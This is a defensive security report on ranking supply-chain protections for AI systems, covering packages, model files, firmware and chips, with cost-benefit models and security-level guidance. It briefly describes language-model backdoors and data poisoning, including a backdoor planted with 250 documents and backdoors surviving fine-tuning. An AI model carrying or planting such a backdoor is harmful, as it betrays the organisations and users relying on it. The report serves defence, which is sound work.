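Whether the company should respond depends on how much the state would gain from the attack. A state that would gain $15 million would attack if the attack cost $10 million, but not if it cost $20 million. If the state would gain only $8 million, the existing defences are enough even with the implant. The company can't detect the implant, so it has to judge whether any state would gain enough to attack and would risk exposing a valuable implant by using it on this target.

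Some attack routes have several steps, and the attacker needs enough resources for all of them. An attack like HAMLOCK requires altering both the model and the chip, so it takes at least as many resources as the two alterations combined, and defenders can stop it by blocking either one.

The defender also knows the attacker's costs only roughly. If a software attack might cost from $10 million to $40 million and a firmware attack from $15 million to $60 million, either could be cheaper, so it makes sense to strengthen defences against both.

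### How much to spend

The expected-loss table assumes that the company buys each control in full or not at all. But a company can often choose how much of a control to buy, for example by inspecting ten servers or a hundred. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) shows how much a company should spend in that case.

Let v be the company's vulnerability, the chance that an attack succeeds without extra spending. Let L be the damage from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that somebody attacks. The expected loss is then vL. If the company spends z, its vulnerability falls to S(z, v), and each further dollar reduces it by less. The company should choose the z that maximises its net benefit:

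(v − S(z, v)) × L − z

An organisation should keep spending until the last dollar avoids one dollar of expected loss. Suppose that the expected loss from packages is $200,000, as above, and that spending z divides it by 1 + z/$50,000 (an invented curve). Spending $50,000 halves the loss, so the total cost, counting both the spending and the remaining expected loss, is $150,000. The total is about $158,000 if it spends $25,000 and about $167,000 if it spends $100,000. The best amount is $50,000, which is 25% of the original expected loss.

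Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of curves relating security spending to the chance of a breach, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss. It is usually far lower. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) reports that mathematicians later showed the bound holds whenever each dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

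Let h be the share of the remaining risk that the last dollar removes. At the best level of spending, that dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar, so h × S × L = 1. Multiplying both sides by z gives z = hz × S × L. Every earlier dollar removed at least the share h, so S is at most v × e^(−hz), and z is therefore at most hz × e^(−hz) × vL. Since x × e^(−x) is never greater than 1/e, z is at most vL/e.

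The 37% figure is a ceiling, so a company shouldn't treat it as a recommended budget. It also isn't universal. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* constructs curves that satisfy all the original conditions but justify spending up to 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one condition on the curve's smoothness can bring the figure close to 100%. These curves start from cases in which enough money removes a threat completely, so the last dollars are unusually effective.

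The invented firmware control also costs more than the ceiling. It costs $25,000, half the expected loss from firmware, but is still worth buying because it avoids $40,000 of that loss. The ceiling doesn't apply because the company can't buy a smaller amount of this control. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that real security spending often comes in fixed increments like this, and treat a smooth curve as a reasonable first approximation.

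Gordon and Loeb's other main result is that the most vulnerable asset isn't always the best one to protect. In one of their families of curves, S = v^(αz + 1), where v is the probability that an attack succeeds with no added spending, S is that probability after spending z, and α measures how effective the spending is. On this curve, the first dollar removes about 35 times as much risk at a vulnerability of 50% as at 99%. This seems to fit an ordinary buyer of GPUs, who is almost completely vulnerable to a Trojan in a finished chip but can buy little that would help.

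Several of the model's assumptions fit a supply chain badly. The model covers one threat over one period and assumes that the company's spending can't change the probability of an attack. It also assumes the company is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about average losses and not about how bad the worst year could be. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses for this reason and say the model isn't meant for protecting national assets.

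Other models relax some of these assumptions. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) allows for several periods and for sudden jumps in how effective spending is, and concludes that a new technology could lower the best level of spending. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, let each attack raise the chance of another soon afterwards. With the settings in one of their simulated examples, each attack directly triggers 0.6 further attacks on average, which makes the long-run attack rate 2.5 times what it would be without this effect.

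In one set of simulations, adjusting spending as attacks arrived worked better than a fixed plan. Supply chain attacks can cluster. For example, the theft of Trivy's credentials led to the attack on LiteLLM days later. A company might therefore reserve part of its budget for the weeks after a supplier announces a breach.

### When attackers can see the defences

In Gordon and Loeb's model, the attacker does not respond to the defender. Ebel and Mitra add an attacker who does, using a Stackelberg game, in which one side moves first and the other sees that move before choosing its own. The defender first spends money to lower the chance that any single attempt succeeds. The attacker then decides how many attempts to make, each at a fixed cost, and stops when another attempt would cost more than it is likely to gain.

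The table applies their formulas to the settings from one of their examples, taking the units to be millions of dollars. A breach costs the defender $10 million and earns the attacker the same amount. Each attempt costs the attacker $1 million and initially has a 75% chance of success. The middle column shows the defence spending that Gordon and Loeb's model would recommend, assuming a single attempt.

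| | No extra spending | Gordon–Loeb amount | Full deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender's spending | $0 | $1.74 million | $6.88 million |
| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 75% | 27% | 9.5% |
| Number of attempts | 1.9 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Chance of a breach | 93% | 69% | 0% |
| Spending plus expected loss | $9.28 million | $8.61 million | $6.88 million |

Moderate spending makes this attacker try harder, because a breach is still worth having and now takes more attempts. Once the chance of success falls to 9.5%, even one attempt isn't worth its cost and the attacker gives up. Ebel and Mitra call the spending needed to reach that point the price of deterrence. Here it is about four times what Gordon and Loeb's model recommends and nearly 70% of the loss from a breach.

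Depending on the costs and the initial vulnerability, the defender may do better by spending nothing or an intermediate amount than by paying for full deterrence. A small change in vulnerability can change which option is best, so a company with only rough estimates should be suspicious of a precise recommendation from such a model.

The model also covers only one system with one way in. In a system with several layers, deterring attacks on packages achieves little if firmware remains cheap to attack. *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026) models this effect for mobile networks. Its attacker sees the defender's design, takes the path with the highest return, and puts in more effort when that return is higher, so every change to the design can change which path the attacker takes. The approach is the cheapest-path method with the attacker's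 effort added.

Fast repair can also discourage attackers. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), the defender divides money between automated testing, human testers who attack the system, and incident response. The attacker pays in advance to search for a flaw and then gains only while the flaw stays usable. In a supply chain, revoking stolen keys within an hour would similarly discourage theft by making it less profitable, provided thieves expect the keys to be revoked that quickly.

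All three games assume that the attacker can see the defence, which is more realistic for some layers than for others. Anyone can read a public project's release process or scan the internet for exposed BMCs. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a data centre X-rays its boards, so inspections may catch an implant but won't deter anyone from planting one unless the owner announces them.

### Games about chip testing

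A chip buyer can't test for every type of Trojan. In *Hardware Trojan Detection Game* (2017), a dishonest manufacturer chooses which type to insert and the buyer chooses which types to test for, and neither knows the other's choice. *The Seeker's Dilemma* (2024) reviews similar games, including some in which the buyer has a limited testing budget.

The best strategy in such a game may be to choose at random. Suppose, with invented figures, that Trojan A would do $20 million of damage and Trojan B $10 million, and that the buyer can test for only one. If the buyer always tests for A, the manufacturer inserts B and causes $10 million of damage. If the buyer tests for A two-thirds of the time and for B the rest of the time, either Trojan causes $6.7 million of damage on average, and the manufacturer can't do better by switching. The same reasoning supports inspecting delivered servers at random,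 so that nobody can predict which ones will be inspected.

These games assume that the buyer has a working test for each type, which is doubtful for the latest AI chips. They also assume that the manufacturer may be dishonest, without estimating how often that happens. They can help a company divide a chip-testing budget, but not decide whether to have one.

### Are hardware attacks rare or hidden?

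There are no confirmed cases of altered silicon in AI chips, which may mean that such attacks are rare or that they are common but undetected. The assumed 0.01% for chips depends on them being rare.

RAND warns that counting detected operations makes advanced attacks look less feasible and less frequent than they are. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that most of the attacks by well-resourced states that they knew of had never become public. RAND also cites a 2013 *Washington Post* report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 and planned to place millions of physical and digital implants.

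This is good evidence that the public record misses many state attacks, but weaker evidence that the missing attacks involve chips, since states can also use software, which is usually cheaper. Discovery also depends on what the attacker does. Owners found the implants in cryptocurrency wallets because their money disappeared, but an implant that only copied data might have gone unnoticed for years.

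After n independent observations with no cases, the true rate is probably below about 3/n (the usual 95% limit). Suppose companies have used AI chips for a total of 100,000 company-years (another invented figure) without a confirmed case of altered silicon. If every compromise became public, the yearly rate would probably be below 0.003%. If only one in 100 became public, the limit would be 0.3%, which is still a tenth of the break-even point for chip inspection.

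However, those observations aren't independent, because thousands of companies use the same few chip designs. The 100,000 company-years might cover only 100 design-years, for example 20 designs used for five years each. The limit would then be 3% per design per year, even if every compromise became public, so a clean record alone can't rule out the break-even probability. But a Trojan in a design harms a particular buyer only if the attacker activates it against that buyer, so an ordinary company's own risk should be much lower.

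The lack of cases also limits more detailed methods such as attack trees, which break an attacker's goal into the steps that could achieve it and combine their probabilities. *Modeling and Assessment of IoT Supply Chain Security Risks* (2020) points out that this requires observed supply chain attacks to learn from, and that a supplier can change the system the tree describes. The paper instead starts from components and their suppliers and calculates how a failure in one would spread. This makes the most important supplier easier to identify, but someone still has to estimate the probability that each one fails.

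### Using ranges instead of single estimates

A company that can't estimate a probability can still ask whether that probability is above or below the break-even point. The ranges here are invented, and a real company would get its own from incident data and expert judgement.

| Control | Break-even probability | Plausible range | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages | 4.3% | 5% to 30% | Buy |
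| Models | 1.3% | 0.1% to 5% | Depends on the estimate |
| Firmware | 0.6% | 0.2% to 4% | Probably buy |
| Chips | 3% | 0.0001% to 0.5% | Don't buy |

Inspecting chips wouldn't be justified whether the probability for chips is 0.0001% or 0.5%, so the company doesn't need to narrow that range, even though it is the widest in the table. Better information would be more useful for models, though not worth much. Suppose the probability for models is equally likely to be 0.2% or 1.8%. At 1.8% the control would avoid $27,000 in expected losses, which is $7,000 more than it costs, but at 0.2% it would cost more than it saves. Finding out which probability is right would therefore have a 50% chance of saving $7,000, so the company shouldn't pay more than $3,500 for that information.

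The estimate can also account for the possibility that chip attacks go undetected. If there is a 90% chance that the true probability is 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is 1%, the average is about 0.11%, nearly all of it from the 1% case. This average is 11 times the original estimate but still less than a twenty-fifth of the break-even point. The decision would change if the company thought there was a 30% chance that the true probability was 10%.

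The damage estimate should also be a range. If a chip compromise could cost $200 million instead of $20 million, inspection would break even at a 0.3% probability of compromise, which is within the plausible range. The same calculation can be used to judge cheaper precautions. The expected loss from chips is $2,000 a year, so a measure that removes a tenth of it is worth $200 a year, which might cover asking a supplier where its servers came from but not buying an X-ray machine.

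*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) uses a break-even calculation to decide whether a company should train a model that is harder to fool. Such models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. If the normal model is 95% accurate, 1% of its inputs are attacks and every mistake costs the same, the harder-to-fool model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worthwhile, even before counting the cost of training it. The paper also applies the argument that attackers take the easiest route. Someone who wants to change a patient's diagnosis, for example, would find it easier to alter the medical record than to alter a scan to fool a model.

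The same paper shows why entering a probability of zero is risky. Raff and colleagues put the probability of data poisoning at about zero, partly because they reasoned that an attacker who had to change a lot of data would do better to spend the effort elsewhere. Two years later, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with only 250 documents, which undermines that argument but doesn't show that poisoning is common. A company that had used a range of 0% to 2% would have known that new evidence could change its decision.

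### Damage that nobody can reverse

Waiting to see what attackers do can be sensible when a company can repair the damage afterwards. Böhme and Moore simulated a defender who faced 25 possible threats and was unsure which would be cheapest for the attacker. With moderate uncertainty, a defender with only one chance to invest bought 12 defences and suffered attacks in 2.4% of rounds. A defender who could add more later started with nine and suffered attacks in 6.1% of rounds, but earned a 53% return on security spending, compared with 31% for the defender with one chance. When uncertainty was high, the defender with one chance bought no defences.

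This strategy suits packages better than chips, because it works only when the defender notices attacks and can add defences quickly. Böhme and Moore find that when defences require a large initial investment, a defender with moderate uncertainty should buy more of them at the start.

The company should therefore consider hardware precautions, such as trusted sourcing, before buying, even if most turn out not to be worthwhile. Once it has installed five years' worth of servers, its remaining options are expensive.

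The damage figure should also include the cost of replacing hardware. If the invented company had to spend another $30 million on new machines after a chip compromise, the total damage would be $50 million and inspection would break even at a compromise probability of 1.2%, still 120 times the assumed probability. Irreversibility narrows the gap between software and hardware, but with these figures the gap remains large.

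### Suppliers that many companies share

A break-in at a shared supplier can cause several losses at once. Suppose the invented company gets its models and firmware from one supplier, and each year there is a 1% chance of a break-in there that compromises both. The expected loss stays at $80,000 a year, because a 1% chance of losing $8 million has the same average as separate 1% chances of losing $3 million and $5 million. But the chance of suffering both losses in one year rises from 0.01% to 1%. A company that could survive either loss but not both should pay something to use separate suppliers, even though this would not lower the expected loss used in the ranking.

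A shared supplier can also change the cheapest path of attack. The company assumed that software and firmware attacks were separate when it raised the cost of the first to $20 million and the second to $30 million. An attacker inside a firm that supplies both software and firmware might be able to switch from one to the other at very little extra cost.

The attacker's reward grows with the number of victims. A $20 million attack isn't worthwhile against one company worth $50,000 to the attacker, but if a supplier has 1,000 such customers, the total reward is $50 million. With chips, reaching many victims can even be cheap, because a Trojan costs less to insert earlier in the design, according to *Information Flow Tracking Methods for Protecting Cyber-Physical Systems against Hardware Trojans* (2023).

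Customers can't solve this problem alone, because suppliers have to do much of the necessary spending. A supplier that considers only its own losses will spend too little. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) summarises an extension of Gordon and Loeb's model to losses that a breach causes to others. In that extension, counting those losses raises the best level of spending by at most 37% of their expected value. If a package publisher's own expected loss is $100,000 and its users' is $10 million (both invented), it should spend at most about $37,000 if it ignores its users' losses and about $3.7 million if it counts them.

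Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the risks from packages, models, firmware and chips on one scale using real probabilities and costs. *Supply Chain Network Security Investment Strategies Based on Nonlinear Budget Constraints* (2025) models competing retailers that each choose their security spending within a budget, but it tests the model only in numerical simulations. A company that wants such a comparison will have to use its own estimates.

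## Setting the order for different organisations, and when to change it

A company that has to rely on its own estimates can still work out most of the order. It can drop any defence it cannot apply, then start with the cheap ones that stop frequent attacks. Only an organisation that a state might target needs to study the cheapest path of attack in detail. The orders below are judgements based on the evidence about each layer, and other defenders could reasonably swap neighbouring items.

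### API customers and companies running open models

A customer of a model API controls its own application and its choice of provider, so its list is short:

1. Protect the application's packages and keys. This means pinning packages by hash, waiting a day before installing ordinary releases, and being able to revoke every key quickly. Programs that call model APIs hold the keys that both LiteLLM attackers wanted.
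2. Limit what an answer can do. The customer can't inspect the model, but its own software can stop an answer from changing records or committing money without a check.
3. Agree terms with the provider, above all prompt notice of breaches and notice before the model changes.
4. Keep dated logs and a fixed set of test questions, and ask the questions again whenever the model changes. They will reveal only the changes they happen to touch.

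This customer has no reason to spend money on securing firmware or chips. It can ask the provider about their security and consider the answers when it renews the contract.

A company running open models starts in the same place but has more to do afterwards:

1. Protect packages, build systems and credentials, as above.
2. Accept only safetensors files, refuse any code that comes with the model, and record the file's hash. This takes little work and removes most of the danger from files that run code. The Australian Signals Directorate also advises using such formats wherever possible, because they rarely have significant downsides.
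3. Restrict the model's permissions, which limits the harm from a backdoor that nobody has found.
4. Record who wrote each fine-tuning example, and have a second person read those that affect payments.
5. Keep a register of tested and approved model versions. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from NIST, add that a person should give final approval before a model goes into production. That also guards against deploying the wrong model by accident.
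6. Scan for backdoors if the model influences large payments. Scanners still miss too much to come earlier.

### Cloud renters and what to demand by contract

A cloud renter controls everything inside the rented machine, so the insurer should begin with the list for open models. Next, it should choose a virtual machine over a bare-metal server and settle the contract. It should then add attestation if the fine-tuned weights or customer data justify it. The last step is to rerun expensive decisions on another vendor's chips.

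The contract comes early because the insurer has the most bargaining power before it signs. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends raising security with vendors early and requiring them to report incidents when they discover them. The demands below combine its suggested terms with others based on the firmware and hardware attacks described earlier.

| Demand | Reason | Evidence to ask for |
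|---|---|---|
| Notice of breaches, including those at the provider's suppliers | The insurer may have only hours to revoke stolen keys | A deadline in hours and a named contact |
| BMCs that customers can't reach, and deadlines for urgent firmware patches | One flaw could expose many servers | A connection test from the rented machine, and patch records |
| Firmware checks and cleared GPU memory between customers | A previous customer may leave an implant, and the next may read leftover data | The written reset procedure |
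| Servers bought from the manufacturer or a closely supervised seller | Someone may have opened a machine from an unknown source | Purchase and delivery records |
| No training on the insurer's data, and a separate cloud location for it | Other people's models or systems could expose the data | Contract terms and storage settings |
| Audit rights | The insurer can't enter the building to check | A recent report from an independent auditor |
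| Continuity and a right to leave | Replacing compromised servers may take months | Capacity on different machines, and export of the insurer's data |
| A written division of responsibilities | Each side may assume that the other is patching something | A list with one responsible party for each layer |

The demand about GPU memory addresses a risk that Guo and Tomlinson describe. If a provider doesn't properly clear a GPU's memory after a task, the next customer on the same hardware may be able to read what remains.

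The provider has suppliers of its own. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for developers that expect attacks by states, calls for main contractors to pass security requirements down to their subcontractors and for buyers to examine suppliers four or five steps away. The insurer can't examine suppliers that far away itself, but it can ask for a clause that binds the provider's direct subcontractors to the same rules.

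A large cloud company may refuse to negotiate with a small insurer. The insurer can then compare several providers' standard terms and accept an auditor's report instead of doing its own audit. If it can get only one concession, it should ask for notice of breaches, because it can act on that information and probably can't get it any other way.

### Owners of data centres

The owner of a data centre can act on every layer, though its control over chips is mostly limited to choosing suppliers. A reasonable order is:

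1. Isolate BMCs and DPUs on a management network, and protect the accounts that can reach it.
2. Patch flaws that let attackers bypass a login, and turn on secure boot and memory access protections.
3. Secure the software that manages the servers, because a malicious package there could reach all of them.
4. Put security terms into the next hardware order, including approved sellers, transport rules, reference boards for inspection and support for attestation.
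5. Compare firmware with known good copies on delivery and between customers.
6. Test processors regularly for wrong arithmetic.
7. Add confidential computing or inspect every server where the value of the models and data justifies it.

Purchase terms come fourth even though hardware attacks are probably rare. The terms take little work to write, and the owner can't add them after placing the order.

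Testing a processor's arithmetic is worthwhile even if nobody plants a Trojan. Guo and Tomlinson describe silent data corruption, in which a processor returns a wrong result without reporting an error, and write that many defective chips escape factory tests. Google screens its hardware, adds checks in software and builds in redundancy. An owner that repeats some calculations to catch these errors also has a small chance of catching a Trojan, but only if a test triggers it.

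### The five security levels as a sequence

RAND's security levels provide an order for adopting measures to protect model weights. Each level should stop attackers whose operational capacity has the same number. From SL2 upwards, each level also includes all the measures from the levels below it. A measure generally belongs to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for the attack it stops.

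| Level | Attackers it should stop | Software and suppliers | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Check the reputation of software before using it | Modern devices that block malicious code |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Review the security of vendors and suppliers | Keep track of every network device |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Keep a software inventory, and hold suppliers to the organisation's own standard | Consider security when choosing hardware |
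| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Require SLSA Level 3 for all software, and run only approved applications | Audit and validate hardware, and use confidential computing where available |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Use only software made internally or by an extremely reliable source | Apply the same limit to hardware, and formally verify key components |

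As the security level rises, supply chain work therefore shifts from vetting suppliers to rejecting most suppliers. An ordinary company can manage SL2's vendor review with a questionnaire and some follow-up. At SL5, a developer might have to write software and build hardware that it would otherwise buy.

RAND introduces SLSA Level 3 surprisingly late, since its own scores suggest that criminals at OC3 will usually succeed through a company's code dependencies. But requiring SLSA Level 3 for all software is hard, because many publishers don't supply the necessary build records. A company that faces criminals can require these records from publishers that do supply them. For other software, it can pin versions and wait before installing new releases. Even a developer at SL4 needs more than SLSA Level 3, since LiteLLM's October attacker used the genuine release process.

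SL3 also requires two independent layers of security, SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight. Extra layers add little if one supplier's firmware runs all of them, just as two-person approval adds little if one break-in exposes both engineers' tokens. A developer should therefore check who supplies each layer before counting it as independent.

Like the feasibility scores, the sequence covers only theft of weights. The insurer could use SL3 as a guide to protecting its fine-tuned weights, but not to deciding whether to trust the base model. The experts RAND interviewed also agreed more about which measures belong in each level than about which matter most, so the sequence orders the levels but not the measures within them.

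### SL5 since 2024

In 2024 RAND wrote that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that developers would probably need help from the national security community. It also called confidential computing nascent and not ready for production. Both planning and hardware have progressed since then.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, published version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026. Security staff from frontier developers, government specialists and data centre companies took part. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, an undated page from the organisation that hosts the group, gives this last period as three to six months.

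NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs protect more than the H100 did, but Thiergart and colleagues still find gaps. Blackwell's memory isolation and code checks depend on protections in the server's main processor, and vendors don't claim that their commercial products withstand physical attacks. Current products also can't stop an attacker from combining operations that are each approved but together leak data.

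There seems to be no public evidence that any developer has reached SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology writes that current best practice falls short of it, and expects that on the present path developers will probably automate AI research before they reach it. That would be a serious failure by the standard's own reasoning, because it is mainly intended for developers close to automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. If that forecast is right and SL5 arrives in 2029, it will come after the model it was meant to protect.

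Private companies may not be able to buy solutions to some of the remaining problems. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private background checks are good enough against states, or whether anyone can reliably detect data poisoned by a sophisticated attacker. They also list as an open question whether suitable AI chips will be available in time.

### Software first or hardware early

The case for putting software first is that software attacks happen more often and a company can quickly defend against them. Attackers compromised LiteLLM twice in 2026, while nobody has publicly confirmed altered silicon in an AI chip. Pinning packages and revoking old keys takes days or weeks, and the company benefits immediately. Software should come first even when the attacker is a state, because a state that can get in through a package doesn't need a chip implant.

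Early hardware spending can also go to waste. A developer that sets its hardware requirements in 2026 may find by 2029 that attackers can defeat the protections it specified, much as TEE.fail defeated confidential computing on machines that customers had already bought. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought that SL3 would be enough against every attacker, and others thought that nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If either group is right, much of the spending beyond SL3 would be wasted.

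Thiergart and colleagues make the best case for starting hardware work early. A security feature has to be in a chip's design before tapeout, when the designer sends the finished design for manufacture, so a customer who asks later has to wait for another generation. Shielding buildings and vetting staff also take a long time. A developer can pin its packages at any time, but if it discovers in 2028 that a state wants its model, it will be too late to add security features to the chips then on sale.

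This argument holds even if hardware attacks are uncommon, as long as there is a realistic chance that the developer will need the protection and the consequences would be serious if it weren't ready. The standard's first version therefore concentrates on work with long lead times and leaves many other necessary measures to later versions.

A developer can find the latest safe start date for each job by counting back from the date when it needs the result. The durations here are invented, and the target is January 2029.

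| Work | Time needed | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| Pin packages and revoke old keys | 1 month | December 2028 |
| Isolate the management network | 3 months | October 2028 |
| Recruit and vet specialist staff | 18 months | July 2027 |
| Build a shielded facility | 30 months | July 2026 |
| Get a new security feature into a chip | 36 months | January 2026 |

With these durations, the deadline for a new chip feature passed two months before the standard appeared, so a developer would have to use features chip designers had already planned or accept a later date.

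The table would be a poor guide to the timing of package work, which can't wait until December 2028 because attacks are already happening. Chip work is also urgent, because the chance to influence a design will disappear. A developer can begin both at once if the early hardware work is mainly writing requirements, talking to chip designers and choosing a site. That work needs different people from those who maintain the build system, and most of the hardware spending comes later.

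Early work is worthwhile when its expected benefit, p × r × D, is greater than its cost, K. p is the chance that the developer will need the protection by the target date, r is how much early work raises the chance of being ready, and D is the cost of not being ready. If p is 25%, r is 20 percentage points and D is $200 million (all invented), the early work is worth up to $10 million. That would justify spending $3 million on design and negotiation but not $100 million on a building. If a state became more likely to take an interest in the developer, the developer could recalculate before committing to construction. The insurer shouldn't start at all, because its p is so close to zero.

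The two approaches conflict when they need the same people or money. A developer with six security engineers and an unfinished software inventory shouldn't assign four of them to chip specifications. RAND generally recommends doing one level well before investing in the next, because costs rise steeply, but says an organisation that has to climb several levels within a few years may need to begin the slowest measures in parallel. That seems the right compromise, though it doesn't settle how much a developer should spend before it knows it needs SL5.

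### An order for a frontier developer

A frontier developer that expects states to attack should start the first two of these jobs together:

1. Close the cheap software routes. The developer should finish its software inventory, secure its release process and bring suppliers up to its own standard. It also needs the rest of SL3, including protection against insiders, or a state will simply use another route.
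2. Put hardware requirements to chip designers and builders. Purchase contracts should specify the security features, including a signed identity for each chip and memory that the host computer can't read.
3. Move the weights to a few isolated systems and physically limit how fast data can leave.
4. Reduce dependence on single suppliers and test what they deliver.
5. Hold outside data in a separate area until it has passed screening.
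6. Move the most valuable work to shielded sites with no external network connection.

The limit on outgoing data should rank high because it works even if the developer never finds the compromised component. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes and the only outgoing connection carries one megabit per second (invented figures). Copying the weights would take about 185 days, even if the thief could use the whole connection. A chip implant would face the same limit as a malicious package. Thiergart and colleagues warn that the limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. It also does nothing against sabotage, and a training technique that fits on one page could still get out.

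For the fourth job, Thiergart and colleagues want a list of suppliers graded by importance, with more than one source where the market allows. They require two encryption devices from different manufacturers, one after the other, on every link between sites, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. Developers should also test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery, for example by checking that the chips reject unsigned firmware. At this stage they should also X-ray critical parts and test them electrically. An ordinary company would waste money on these checks, but they make sense for this developer because it has already made easier attacks difficult.

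Private companies can't do all of this alone. The US government's Trusted Foundry programme could supply some components, but private companies need a government contract to use it. A developer that wants access should start negotiating early, because this could take as long as changing a chip.

### How official guidance ranks the measures

Official guidance provides good checklists of defences but little help with the order in which to adopt them. The joint guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from seven other countries groups its measures by component: data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and outside services. It leaves each organisation to set priorities through its own risk assessment.

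The agencies first published the guidance in October 2025, and the Australian Signals Directorate updated its web page in March 2026. The sentence that leaves the priorities to each organisation appears in both the updated page and the 2025 edition on NCSC New Zealand's site, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, so the update didn't add a ranking.

The length of each part of the guidance doesn't indicate its priority, so the short hardware part isn't evidence that firmware matters less than models. Models get 11 kinds of mitigation and data gets eight, while infrastructure and hardware share a single paragraph. The guidance concentrates on what is new about AI, and it describes most hardware risks as the same as those in other computer systems.

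The joint guidance gives a few hints about order. It recommends prioritising suppliers responsible for critical security functions, advice that would have drawn attention to a scanner like Trivy. It ranks prevention above detection for data risks, and it acknowledges that training several models for comparison may be impractical when the risk is low. The agencies also describe pruning and fine-tuning models as effective ways to reduce some tampering, but backdoors have survived both in experiments, so a company shouldn't give these methods higher priority on the strength of the guidance.

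NIST's Cyber AI Profile comes closer to a ranking. It assigns one of three priority grades to each outcome in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, such as keeping an inventory of hardware. Those grades can help a security team decide which part of its programme to improve first. However, many outcomes apply to several layers at once, so the team can't use a grade for "keep an inventory" to decide whether to start with packages or firmware. Many outcomes also share a grade, and the team still has to rank those by cost and likely attackers.

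Guo and Tomlinson's draft, NIST SP 800-239, covers the computing systems inside AI data centres. It describes 14 groups of threats and challenges and six groups of possible solutions, without ranking either. It does call firmware threats "among the most significant" for these data centres, which supports putting BMCs at the top of an owner's list, but it doesn't compare the frequency or cost of firmware attacks with those of other attacks.

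The draft also describes supply chain threats but leaves full treatment of the supply chain, staff and buildings to a related project, which is why it does not cover how to buy a server. Public comments closed on 25 September 2026, so the list could still change in a final version. An organisation that uses any of these documents should record the version and check for a new one when it next reviews its priorities.

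### When to reopen the ranking

A yearly review is enough for slow changes, but some events should prompt a new look immediately.

| Event | What may move up the list |
|---|---|
| The model becomes more valuable or gains new powers | Permissions, backdoor testing, protection of weights |
| A new class of attacker takes an interest | Whatever is now the cheapest path for that attacker |
| The organisation moves from rented to owned hardware | BMC isolation, firmware patching, trusted sourcing |
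| A supplier announces a breach | Revoking keys and checking installed versions |
| Two suppliers merge or begin sharing systems | Separate sources for important components |
| Researchers break a defence that the organisation relies on | The next independent barrier |
| A useful defence becomes much cheaper | That defence, even if the danger hasn't changed |
| Someone confirms a chip implant | Depends on where the implant was and who received it |

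If the insurer has to reorder its defences, the most likely reason is a change in what its own model does. If it lets the model approve claims, a fraudster could use a backdoor to get paid directly. Checks outside the model and tests on a second vendor's chips would then deserve more money, even if attackers were no more capable than before. If it instead trains the model on confidential customer records, the weights would become more valuable and the case for attestation stronger.

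The insurer may face new attackers if it takes on a client such as a military base, or if AI makes attacks cheaper. Guo and Tomlinson report that the average time between publication of a flaw and its first known exploitation has fallen sharply since 2018. A company that sees this in its own field should shorten its patching deadlines and install more releases without waiting.

Moving from rented to owned servers changes the insurer's ranking of defences more than any other event it controls. The insurer takes on duties that it had only asked a provider about. It should redo the ranking before ordering the servers, while it can still choose the seller, require attestation and set delivery terms.

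If a confirmed chip implant made headlines, companies under pressure to buy inspection equipment should first find out where the attacker made the change. If someone had added a part to boards from one reseller, as with the cryptocurrency wallets, other buyers would mainly need to check their sources and look for the same part. If the change was in the masks for a widely used GPU, every owner of that GPU would have it, and X-raying the boards wouldn't help. Owners would need to know what triggers it, whether it changes answers or leaks data, and whether they can block it while they wait for replacements. The insurer could move its model to another vendor's chips within days if it had already tested the model on them.
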